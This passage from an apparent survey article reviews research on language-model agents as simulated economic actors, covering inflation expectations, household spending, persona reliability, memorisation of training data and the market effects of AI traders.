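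The proposal to use language models in this way goes back to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always makes the best choice, by giving this person a budget and preferences and deducing what happens. Horton and colleagues describe the budget and preferences to a language model in words, record its answer, and call the result *Homo silicus*. They argue that it can tell us something about people because developers train models to respond as people would, and because the training text contains many discussions of what to buy, how to bargain and when to change jobs. The text also contains most published social science, so a model may simply repeat a known result.

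In 1986, Daniel Kahneman and co-authors asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm, and about 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same question with six different political outlooks and four different new prices, running each combination 100 times. Left-leaning agents always judged the rise to $20 unfair, conservative and libertarian agents were more tolerant, and agents generally judged larger rises more harshly. But in about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same, which would be unlikely among 100 real conservatives, for example.

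To check for recall, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write versions with other goods and settings. The pattern held, so it does not depend on the snow shovel example. It could still come from a general stereotype in the training text about how socialists and libertarians view prices. Some models strongly preferred whichever option the question presented as the status quo, as people do, while others barely did.

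Horton and colleagues see these simulations as closer to economic theory than to experiments, and recommend them mainly for trying out ideas before testing real people. A hundred identical answers do little harm in that use, but they matter more when the answers serve as the decisions of households in a simulated economy.

### Expectations of inflation

Inflation expectations appear directly in the modern Phillips curve, so several teams have tried to simulate them. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) generated forecasts by showing a language model *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021. The forecasts closely matched surveys of professional forecasters, individual investors and finance chiefs. Like the professionals' average forecast, they reacted too little to news.

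Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, built personas from the backgrounds of real participants in a long-running US survey and gave them the data available at the time. Across 23 economic variables from 1999 to 2023, the simulated forecasts matched the human panel's typical forecast, the way its forecasts changed and the spread between forecasters. Of these studies, this one matched the spread best. However, each prompt contained the human panel's median forecast from an earlier round. Slides on the project, *Simulating the SPF* (2025), explain that the median stands in for information that forecasters have and the model lacks. Because professional forecasts change slowly, staying close to this median would be enough for a model to do well on typical forecasts.

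Households are a harder case because they disagree much more. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to answer the Bank of England's survey of British households at the peak of the 2022–23 inflation surge. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it did not cover the surge. Each prompt described a respondent's age, income, housing, class and region, and gave recent price rises for food, energy and other goods. Of the seven temperatures tried on the November 2022 survey, the highest, 1.5, fitted people's answers best. The table shows the averages for February 2023, in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

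| Inflation | People | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.6 (4.9) | 10.8 (3.8) | 9.4 (5.0) |
| In one year | 5.1 (4.8) | 6.3 (2.1) | 6.1 (3.0) |
| In two years | 3.8 (4.6) | 5.7 (1.8) | 5.6 (2.9) |
| In five years | 3.9 (4.8) | 5.4 (1.8) | 5.4 (2.5) |

At the higher temperature, the answers about current inflation have almost exactly the right spread. But the model gets this spread by answering more randomly, and real disagreement is not random. People who think inflation is high now also tend to expect high inflation in a year, with a correlation of 0.43. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.18 at temperature 0 and 0.08 at temperature 1.5. A simulated household with random expectations would worry about inflation one month and forget about it the next, while a real household may worry about it for years.

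The model also failed to predict individuals' answers. The correlation between a respondent's answer and the model's answer for that respondent never exceeded 0.07. Some of this error is unavoidable, since two real people of the same age, income and region also disagree. Nobody has measured how well the best possible forecast would do.

In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) gave simulated households personal characteristics, earlier expectations and social media posts, and gave simulated experts professional backgrounds and access to a search engine. They repeated two survey experiments on inflation, unemployment and house prices, and forecast answers to the 2025 Michigan consumer survey. The distributions of the agents' answers had shapes similar to the human ones but were narrower. When the researchers removed the agents' components one at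 a time, the earlier expectations mattered most for the shape.

Those earlier expectations come largely from surveys of real people, so some of the variety among the agents comes from the data the researchers gave them. This is reasonable for predicting the next round of a survey. But a simulated economy that runs for twenty years has no real survey answers to draw on after the start, and nobody has shown that the variety would last.

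### Spending a pay rise and finding a job

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of household decisions. It turns six US surveys into 32 prediction tasks about spending, income, work, housing and expectations, and runs 13 language models on them. Each prompt gives a household's background, its past behaviour and the state of the economy. The simplest baseline predicts no change. A stricter one, a statistical method called gradient-boosted trees, is trained on each task separately, using the same information.

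The best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, is a general-purpose model with no training on these tasks. Its numerical error was 12% below that of the no-change forecast, compared with 19% below for the trees. The language models did about as well on data from after their training ended, so recall does not seem to explain their performance.

Huang and colleagues asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while three of the strongest models predicted 30% to 40%. This error would matter a great deal in a simulated economy. Economics textbooks are one plausible source, because in the standard theory people spend most of a permanent rise.

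The same models also wrongly predicted that 94% to 100% of the unemployed workers in one task would still be unemployed a month later, when about half were. Such a prediction can be sensible for one person. If a worker has a 60% chance of still being unemployed, "still unemployed" is the best single guess. But if everyone in a simulation acts on the best single guess, almost nobody finds work. Suppose that 2% of workers lose their jobs each month. If half of the unemployed find work each month, unemployment settles at just under 4%. If only 6% do, it settles at 25%.

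Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, measured the typical answer and the spread separately. They took 1,000 households from the New York Fed's spending survey, which asks how people would react to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in earnings and offers seven answers. To test typical answers, they calculated how often a model's answer is more common among people than a randomly chosen person's answer:

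$$W = \sum_k \sum_l q_k\, p_l\, \mathbf{1}[p_k > p_l]$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose answer $k$, $q_k$ is the model's share, and the last term is 1 if more people chose $k$ than $l$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 40% of people choose A, 35% B and 25% C. A model that always answers A scores 60%, while people compared with one another score 33%, so by this measure the model appears more human than people do, even though its answers never vary.

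To test the spread of answers, Saxena and colleagues measured the distance between the models' distribution and the households', with zero meaning a perfect match. Picking among the seven answers at random, a behaviour-free policy, would score 0.66. All but two of the language models did worse, scoring from 1.22 to 2.47, although they were given each household's age, income, education and home state.

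Saxena and colleagues also used language models to repeat a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard office schedule and an alternative, such as working from home, at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of applicants choosing the alternative shifted gradually, whereas the models switched abruptly from one job to the other. The original researchers estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants had chosen at random through inattention. Saxena and colleagues removed this share before comparing the applicants with the models, so inattention does not explain the difference.

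*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* reports that when language models played a networked Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But the individual agents varied less than people and responded differently to other players' choices.

### Why the spread changes the total

Suppose a household buys a car early if it expects inflation above 5%, and consider two populations of 100 households. In the first, everyone expects 4%. In the second, half expect 1% and half expect 7%, so the average is also 4%. Nobody in the first population buys early, and 50 households in the second do. If everyone's expectation rises by two percentage points, all 100 households in the first population buy early, while the number in the second stays at 50.

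More realistic distributions give a less extreme version of the same result. The five-year expectations in the Bank of England survey have a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points among people and 1.8 for GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. If both distributions are normal and both averages rise from 4% to 6%, the share of early buyers rises from 42% to 58% among people and from 29% to 71% among the simulated households. The simulated economy reacts more than two and a half times as strongly to the same news, although its average expectation is right.

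Without a threshold in the rule, the spread would not matter. If every household spent $10 more for each extra point of expected inflation, both populations would spend the same amount. EconAgent is closer to this case because it adds up what all the households want to buy, so too little variety probably matters less there than in a stock market.

When agents react to one another, too little variety can also stop a simulation from producing a crash. An example the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave in 1978, about a riot, applies equally well to investors. Suppose each of 100 investors sells once a certain number of others have sold. If these numbers run from 0 to 99, the first investor sells unprompted, which triggers the second, and so on until everyone has sold. If all 100 instead have the average number, 49.5, nobody sells. A researcher therefore cannot correct for lost variety by assuming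 that it always makes a simulation too volatile or always makes it too calm.

### Whether personas create the missing variety

Most builders give agents personas to try to make them differ. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* took its personas from behavioural finance and tested whether the agents then changed their trading style as the theories predict.

The simulation had 32 agents, one for every combination of four traits (present or absent) and two starting styles, technical and fundamental. They traded five US shares at real 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own profit, the profit of the other style and the number of agents using each style, and decided whether to switch. Loss-averse agents should stick with their style after poor results. Herding agents should join the majority. Agents sensitive to wealth differences should switch when the other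 style has earned more, and agents sensitive to mispricing should become fundamental traders when prices move away from estimated value.

The table shows how often an agent with a trait scored higher on the matching measure than an agent without it. A trait with no effect would give 50%, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Trait | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen 2.5 72B | Rule-based agents |
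|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84%* | 79%* | 76%* | 79%* | 78%* |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68%* | 81%* |
| Wealth differences | 68%* | 59% | 51% | 51% | 93%* |
| Mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 72%* |

Only loss aversion produced significant results in all four language models. The other two significant results among these models, for Qwen and GPT-4o mini, both had p-values of 0.04. They are weak evidence, because about one of the 16 tests would reach that level by chance. Loss aversion may have worked partly because it is easy to follow, since the agent only has to stay where it is.

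The study also compares its agents with theory, not with the records of real investors. Its rule-based agents follow rules inspired by the same literature, so their success shows that the measures can detect the traits, but not whether real investors have them. The study measures how well language models carry out a persona. On this evidence, a researcher who writes "you tend to follow the crowd" into a prompt cannot assume that the agent will do so.

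Cao and colleagues found that agents responded just as unreliably to descriptions of their attitude to risk. StockAgent's value investors placed much larger orders at the most cautious level than at the next most cautious, and TwinMarket's value investors placed larger orders under the middle description (3.65%) than under the boldest (0.91%). StockAgent's noise investors did place smaller orders as the descriptions became more cautious, so the descriptions had some effect.

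In a separate test, Cao and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of ten attitudes to risk, from extremely cautious to extremely aggressive. The model answered each of the 100 descriptions 50 times, each time choosing a change in position from −100 to +100 in steps of 25. To measure chance variation, the researchers repeatedly split the 50 answers to one description into two random halves and measured the distance between the halves. They set their threshold at a distance that only 5% of splits exceeded.

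Of the pairs of paraphrases meant to express the same attitude, 44% differed by more than this threshold. The true figure may be higher, because halves of 25 answers differ by chance more than full sets of 50 do. Paraphrasing still had less effect than a real change in attitude, with a median distance of 0.034 between paraphrases and 0.146 between neighbouring attitudes. Personas therefore carry information about risk, but their wording adds a good deal of noise. Extreme personas also outweighed market signals. The most aggressive agent bought almost as much as it could despite strongly negative signals.

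### Calibration, theory and explicit rules

One response is to train the model on human data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on about 100,000 examples from 18 of their tasks. They reserved the other 14, which concern responses to policies and shocks such as stimulus payments or job losses, for testing. On numerical tasks of the kind it had trained on, the fine-tuned model beat Fable 5.1, provided they averaged 16 predictions for each household.

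Huang and colleagues report that the gains carried over to the policy tasks, but the model remained poor at them. With averaging, its numerical error was 1.13 times that of a forecast that households would not respond. Without averaging, the ratio was 1.43 before fine-tuning and 1.30 after it. The ratio for Fable 5.1 was 0.86 without this training. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, got worse on these tasks after fine-tuning, with its ratio rising from 1.04 to 1.18. Fine-tuning on ordinary years therefore did not teach the models how households respond to a new policy, and predicting that response is the main reason to simulate households.

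Averaging also reduces variation between guesses, which helps prediction but hurts simulation. The mean of 16 guesses is usually closer to the truth than a single guess, but a population made of such means varies less than one made of single guesses.

Saxena and colleagues study specialised decision models, which address the spread of human answers more directly by returning a probability for each option instead of text. The four leading decision models came closer to the human distribution than every language model in the spending survey, and in 79 of 80 comparisons in economic games, though the language models were better at predicting the typical human choice in the games. The decision models were also about ten times as fast as the fastest language model. But all these tests compare answers at one moment. If a simulation draws a fresh answer from the probabilities every month, the same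 household may be thrifty one month and extravagant the next, as with GPT-3.5 at a high temperature.

Another response is to put economic theory into the prompt and test the agents in a new situation. Horton and colleagues told agents to care about equality, efficiency or their own gain, and the agents chose accordingly in dictator games. The researchers used these results to build a mixed group of agents, which behaved more like human subjects in more complicated two-stage games. This is more convincing than fitting a prompt to a single game, because the mixture could have failed in the second set of games.

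*Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' answers with real ones from the New York Fed's consumer survey. The agents responded more weakly to trends than people did and gave the most common answers too often. Liu, Wang and colleagues then had a language model map cause and effect from published economics, tracing the steps from a shock to a decision. Their program adds the relevant steps to each agent's prompt. This brought the agents closer to the human trends and variety in the survey, and the paper also tests the method inside EconAgent, a simulated economy. The risk, as with some of the trading prompts, is that the prompt then contains the result the agents are meant to produce. A better test would be a case where people depart from the textbook, such as the median household that spends only 5% of a pay rise.

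The third response, which Cao and colleagues chose for SUM, uses the language model to read the news and formulas to set the trades. In their test, each step up in caution led to smaller orders, for all three types of investor. SUM's orders also varied much less when Cao and colleagues repeated the same decision. Giving the model a number for risk tolerance instead of a description helped only partly. The average trade still moved the wrong way in one of the nine steps between neighbouring levels of risk tolerance, compared with three of nine with descriptions.

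The formula is bound to succeed because it divides the expected return by the investor's caution. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of control does not make investors realistic. For example, in their simulation of 2025, SUM's noise investors, who trade on sentiment, gained 102%, while the real shares rose by about 17%. Studies of real households find that those who trade most usually earn less than the market.

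Written rules again let the modeller choose how agents behave, a freedom that language models were supposed to reduce. SUM, for example, sets the range of its caution parameter, 0.04 to 0.12, by hand. It could instead estimate the range from records of real trades, such as those TwinMarket used to write its personas, and then test the formula on investors whose trades were not used in the estimate.

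## Crises, historical episodes and what the model already knows

Simulated households and investors would be most useful for events that ordinary survey records barely cover, such as a pandemic or a market panic. Language-model agents seem well suited to these events, because a researcher can describe a shock in one sentence and run the simulation again. In several such studies, the agents reacted in the direction most readers would expect. The reason for their reactions is harder to establish, because the prompt may describe the reaction along with the shock, and the model's training text may include accounts of the episode.

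### A pandemic in one sentence

Li and colleagues tested EconAgent on COVID-19 by adding one sentence to the households' prompts from March 2020 onwards, telling them that the federal government had declared a national emergency in response to a large outbreak in the United States. Simulated unemployment surged in early 2020 and was still clearly higher after 2021 than in a run without the sentence. They claim only a qualitative match, since their numbers differ from the real ones.

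The sentence did not mention jobs, so the economic consequences came from the model. One household's reflection mentioned "widespread unemployment and uncertainty" and concluded that worries about health and job security had probably affected its willingness to work. Interaction between households probably contributed little to the first jump in unemployment, since they all read the same sentence and many became less willing to work. EconAgent defines unemployment as the share of household-months without work, so this reluctance could directly raise the rate.

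Real unemployment rose because employers closed or lost customers and laid off millions of people who wanted to work. EconAgent has no employers, so its unemployment rose for a different reason. The timing also differs. Li and colleagues date the surge to the first quarter of 2020, but the official US rate averaged under 4% in that quarter and about 13% in the next.

Li and colleagues attribute the lasting rise to the lack of government support in the simulation. A simpler explanation is that the sentence about a national emergency stayed in the households' monthly prompts long after the outbreak began. Deleting it after a year would show whether the economy itself had changed or the households were just responding to the latest prompt.

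The monthly prompts also give the calendar date, so households in the run without the added sentence went through the spring of 2020 too. They did not react in the same way, so the date alone was not enough to set off a pandemic response. But the training data of the GPT-3.5 version behind EconAgent ran to September 2021 and included about eighteen months of reports on what followed the emergency. The added sentence could have led the model to draw on those reports.

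### Rumours that describe a panic

TwinMarket's investors read a forum, so a shock can spread among them. Each day, Yang and colleagues chose the most important news and sent it to the investors with the most connections. In a second run, they replaced this news with invented bad news. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.495 to 0.997, investors' valuations were 27.5% lower than in the normal run, and prices fell sharply.

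A ratio of 0.997 means that investors sold about as much as they bought, though Yang and colleagues describe this as panic selling. The normal run is more unusual, because investors bought about twice as much as they sold while prices stayed stable.

The rumours went well beyond bad economic news. One of the first day's items claimed that investors were "panic selling". Another claimed that COSCO Shipping was close to bankruptcy and that its shares might become worthless. A third described a collapse in sales of Moutai, the luxury liquor, and a sell-off across the whole consumer sector. COSCO Shipping and Moutai make up 52% of TwinMarket's transport index and 69% of its consumer goods index, respectively. An agent that sells after reading these rumours has understood them, but it hasn't necessarily panicked as a person might.

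The normal run was not neutral either, because its first day's news included an interest-rate cut by the Chinese central bank and forecasts of more cuts. The experiment therefore compares very bad news with fairly good news.

The spread of the rumours could have come from interaction, since only well-connected investors received them directly and the others would have had to learn of them from posts. Yang and colleagues also report that groups of investors with similar trades became more tightly clustered under the rumours. But the selling ratio and the fall in valuations are comparisons between whole runs, and they would look much the same if the well-connected investors had done most of the selling. Switching off the forum would isolate its contribution. It would also help to rewrite the rumours to report the bad news without saying how other investors had responded.

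### Real events, with the real news

*MarketSim* simulates three kinds of real event (the tariff shock, the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025 and earnings announcements) using news from the time. The manager agents set a price after reading this news, so the direction of a move depends largely on how the language model interprets the news. The minute-by-minute path depends on how thousands of orders interact in the order book.

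Financial news often reports what prices have just done. An example in the paper's overview of the system begins "Nasdaq clobbered, S&P 500 tumbles as AI fears rock Nvidia". Real fund managers read such headlines too, so this is a fair input as long as it reaches the agents only after the fall. But an agent can sell after reading it without understanding why a cheap Chinese model might hurt an American chip maker. The informative part of the simulation is what the agents do between the first reports about DeepSeek and the first reports of the crash.

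*Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* avoids this problem by using generic shocks, such as an interest-rate cut, instead of a particular day's news. Its agents' responses showed a grasp of market dynamics and policy. But economics textbooks explain how a rate cut usually affects share prices, so this tests whether the model knows the textbook answer and can act on it.

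### Testing what a model remembers

If simulated investors sell after receiving the news of 28 February 2020, the simulation doesn't show why. They may have judged the news to be bad, or the model may have learned in training that US share prices kept falling until late March, to about a third below their peak.

A researcher can check for the second possibility by questioning the model outside the simulation. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o the name of a data series and a date, and asked for the value. Their version's training data ends in October 2023, so they could compare its answers for dates before and after that.

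| GPT-4o's answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error (percentage points) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation, average error (percentage points) | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, correct direction of daily change | 81% | 46% |
| *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines, correct month and year | 90% | 21% |

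Official unemployment rates have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.03 means the model gave the exact figure in most months. It also gave the exact figures for monthly job growth in the nine years before the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also showed the model undated sets of about nine headlines, and it named the exact day for 47% of the sets from its training period.

They then repeated the S&P 500 test with the closing levels of the previous two days in the prompt. The average error was now similar before and after the cutoff, at 0.50% and 0.64%, but the model got the direction right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after. An index usually moves by less than 1% in a day, so anyone who knows yesterday's level can get close to today's. A small error in a simulated price is therefore not evidence for or against recall, but the model's accuracy on the direction of changes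 can reveal it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 did not stop it from using later knowledge. When asked whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. For the few quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. Setting the date to June 2023 in a prompt, as TwinMarket does, therefore does not reliably keep later knowledge out. According to a Federal Reserve study cited in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), models also remember the release dates of economic data only approximately, sometimes missing them by several days.

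Recall can also affect an agent that never retrieves a number. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a housing article from 2007. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify it as optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. If so, the model's answer about the past is suspect, and this applies to nearly everything a simulated investor does.

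Their theoretical result is even more discouraging. If a model's training data included the outcome, a correct forecast may come from skill or from memory, and a wrong forecast may come from the model role-playing someone who does not know the outcome. No set of prompts can separate these cases. For example, a simulated crowd that stays calm in February 2020 may have failed to foresee the crash, or it may be reproducing a well-known story about complacent investors.

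### TwinMarket's five months

TwinMarket used GPT-4o to simulate trading from 15 June to 15 November 2023. If Yang and colleagues used a version with the same October 2023 cutoff, about 70 of the roughly 100 trading days fall inside the training period. The agents saw real dates, news and company names, cues that helped GPT-4o recall prices and dates in Lopez-Lira's tests.

This does not mean that the agents remembered the market. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recall of American data, and it varied a great deal between shares. Yang and colleagues built their ten sector indexes themselves, so there were no published closing levels to memorise. A model is more likely to remember that Chinese property companies did badly one summer than the exact value at which an index closed, but the vaguer memory would be enough for deciding whether to buy a property index.

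Recall matters most for the run with 1,000 investors, whose index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one. If the simulated index followed the real one until the end of September and then drifted away, recall would be a likely explanation. Yang and colleagues give only one correlation for the whole period. Splitting the period at the cutoff would leave fewer than 30 trading days after it, and a correlation of daily returns over so few days is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so only a very large change would be detectable.

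The rumour experiment is less exposed to this problem because the rumours were invented, so the model could not have read what happened next. It could still draw on many accounts of other panics, in which investors read bad news and sell.

### Recognising the experiment

A model can also memorise a scientific study. The laboratory market in *Machine Spirits* repeats an experiment published in 2008, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' written justifications for signs of familiarity with the study. They also showed each model only the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment, its main result and the height of the bubble.

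OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3 Flash showed signs of knowing the experiment in their justifications, and could identify it and its result. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could also identify both when asked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify only the result. The other ten models showed no signs of knowing the experiment, and none of the models could give the height of the bubble.

Of the five models that knew something about the published result, only o3 formed bubbles, compared with four of the ten that showed no signs of knowing it. If the models were copying the result, the first group should have formed bubbles more often, so copying seems a poor explanation for the bubbles in general. Saxena and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

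Recall gave some agents an advantage that the human participants lacked. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the formula that turns forecasts into prices, although neither the prompt nor the original instructions contained it. It used this knowledge to earn more in markets with Qwen3-14B. Recall can therefore make an agent less like the 2008 volunteers, who were not given the formula.

Saxena and colleagues advise caution about using o3 as a stand-in for people, even though it forms bubbles. They regard Qwen3-14B as safer because it showed no signs of recognition in their tests. That is sensible, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such tests set only a lower limit on what a model remembers. A different question might have revealed recognition that these tests missed.

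### Remedies and their weaknesses

The cleanest remedy is to test a model on events after its training cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies the strictest form of this test, asking models to estimate economic indicators before their official release, when nobody can have published the answer. But little data accumulates after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 405 months of inflation figures from before it and 17 from after. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time would get at least 13 of 17 months right about once in eight attempts, and could easily be mistaken for one who is right 80% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of reporting results from the training period and adding a small later sample as a check.

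The shortage is worse for crises, since several years may pass without one. Crises also go out of date as tests. *MarketSim*'s scenarios would be fair tests for a model trained up to the end of 2024, which could not have read about the DeepSeek sell-off or the April 2025 tariffs, but they would be contaminated for a model trained a year later. A team that upgrades its underlying model may lose its best test without noticing.

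Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the event. A model trained on text up to 2019 could be given EconAgent's sentence about the pandemic without having been trained on what followed. Researchers have trained families of such models, one for each period. This is expensive, and a model trained on less text may also be less capable. In the laboratory markets, a model's capability changed how agents traded, so a less capable model might behave unlike people for that reason, even with no training text about the event.

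Training a finished model to forget is no substitute for knowing what it was trained on, because researchers cannot tell from the outside whether it has lost the information or only learned to withhold it. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a model's predictions can be trusted only with some guarantee about its training data. For most commercial models, outsiders know little about that data beyond an approximate cutoff date.

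Disguising names takes less work. StockAgent's two shares appear only as A, which *Shachi* describes as a ten-year-old chemical stock, and B, a three-year-old technology stock. With so little detail, a model probably wouldn't recognise them. Longer texts are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of company earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also got the quarter and year right 93% of the time.

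Anonymising text can also remove more than the model's recall of events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat forecasts from the originals, even within the training period. Apparently the model's general associations with the companies had harmed the forecasts more than its recall had improved them. Some events cannot be disguised. Any model trained since 2020 would recognise a national emergency over a new respiratory disease, even if the country's name were changed.

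The last option is to change the details and see whether the agents adapt. Horton and colleagues compare a model to a student preparing for a game theory exam, who may have memorised the answers to old questions or learned how to solve new ones. Changing the payoffs in a game distinguishes memorising from learning. The same method works in the laboratory markets, where the usual dividend of 3 and interest rate of 5% give a share a value of 60. With a dividend of 4 and a rate of 8%, the value is 50, and an agent that still forecasts 60 has probably remembered the number.

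Changing the experiment detects memorised numbers better than memorised stories. An agent that has learned only that prices in such experiments rise and then crash could produce a bubble around 50 as easily as one around 60. There are also no human results to compare with until someone runs the changed experiment with people. Horton and colleagues add that memory isn't always a fault, since a model that has absorbed much about human behaviour may be realistic enough for many uses. They also warn that agents may behave as published theories predict because the model was trained on text describing those theories.

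None of these remedies is sufficient alone, so it is also useful to measure how much a model's results depend on recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorised material. For a simulated crisis, the simplest check is Lopez-Lira's direct question, which a researcher could ask before building the simulation.

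### When language models are the traders

Ross and colleagues simulated a market to study what happens as AI traders spread. Their language models represent AI traders rather than people, so they compared prices with a fundamental value they had set and with prices in a market of only noise traders, not with human data.

Language-model traders made prices in this market more accurate when their information was sound. In one set of runs, every trader received eight rotating, generic comments each round that pointed in different directions. Every order the models placed pushed the price towards fundamental value, and the price stayed closer to that value than it did with noise traders alone.

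In the other set, all eight comments repeated the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the comments would have estimated it at 92 to 96 and sold at 100, when buying was needed to raise the price to 120. Only 68% of Gemini's orders now went in the right direction, 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's. The price was less accurate than in the market of noise traders, and each additional language-model trader made it less accurate.

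Ross and colleagues explain the danger by splitting each order into a response to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large crowd. If they are correlated, part of them survives however many traders there are. With $N$ traders, a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each remainder and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average remainder is

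$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. In their test of seven models on 64 trading decisions, $\sigma^2$ was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight models therefore leaves a variance of about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent. Adding a thousand more models would barely reduce the 0.011.

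The paper's claim that better models can create riskier systems rests on the finding that these remainders are more alike between more capable models. The evidence is suggestive, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported p-value of 0.001 is too low. A higher correlation also raises the risk only if the remainders do not shrink at the same time, and the regression on capability does not test that.

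Very different traders would also make the same mistake if they all received and believed the same eight false comments, so the misinformation result does not depend on the models being alike. Ross and colleagues recognise that mixing models from several companies would remove errors peculiar to one family of models but not errors that come from shared news. They tested misinformation with one model at a time, so they did not measure how much a mixture would help.

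However, noise traders are a weak benchmark for policy. False news cannot mislead them because they ignore news, and they are not the traders that AI systems will replace. To learn whether AI traders would make today's markets riskier, a researcher would have to give the same false comments to professional investors and older trading algorithms. Human data would then serve as a record of the behaviour being replaced, and the AI traders would not have to resemble it.

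When the traders being modelled are AI systems, recall of past crashes makes a simulation more faithful, because an AI system that trades real money has also been trained on accounts of 1929, 2008 and 2020. But the real system cannot recall next week's prices, so a simulation set inside the training period would still exaggerate how well such traders forecast and how quickly they correct mispricing. Data from after the training cutoff are therefore still needed.

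The natural comparison is with records of real AI traders, and a few exist. *Machine Spirits* cites Alpha Arena, a 2025 project in which the company Nof1 gave six leading language models the same prompt and $10,000 each to trade in real markets. Researchers could use their orders to test whether the correlation that Ross and colleagues found in 64 artificial decisions also appears when models trade real money, though the shared prompt would itself increase the correlation.
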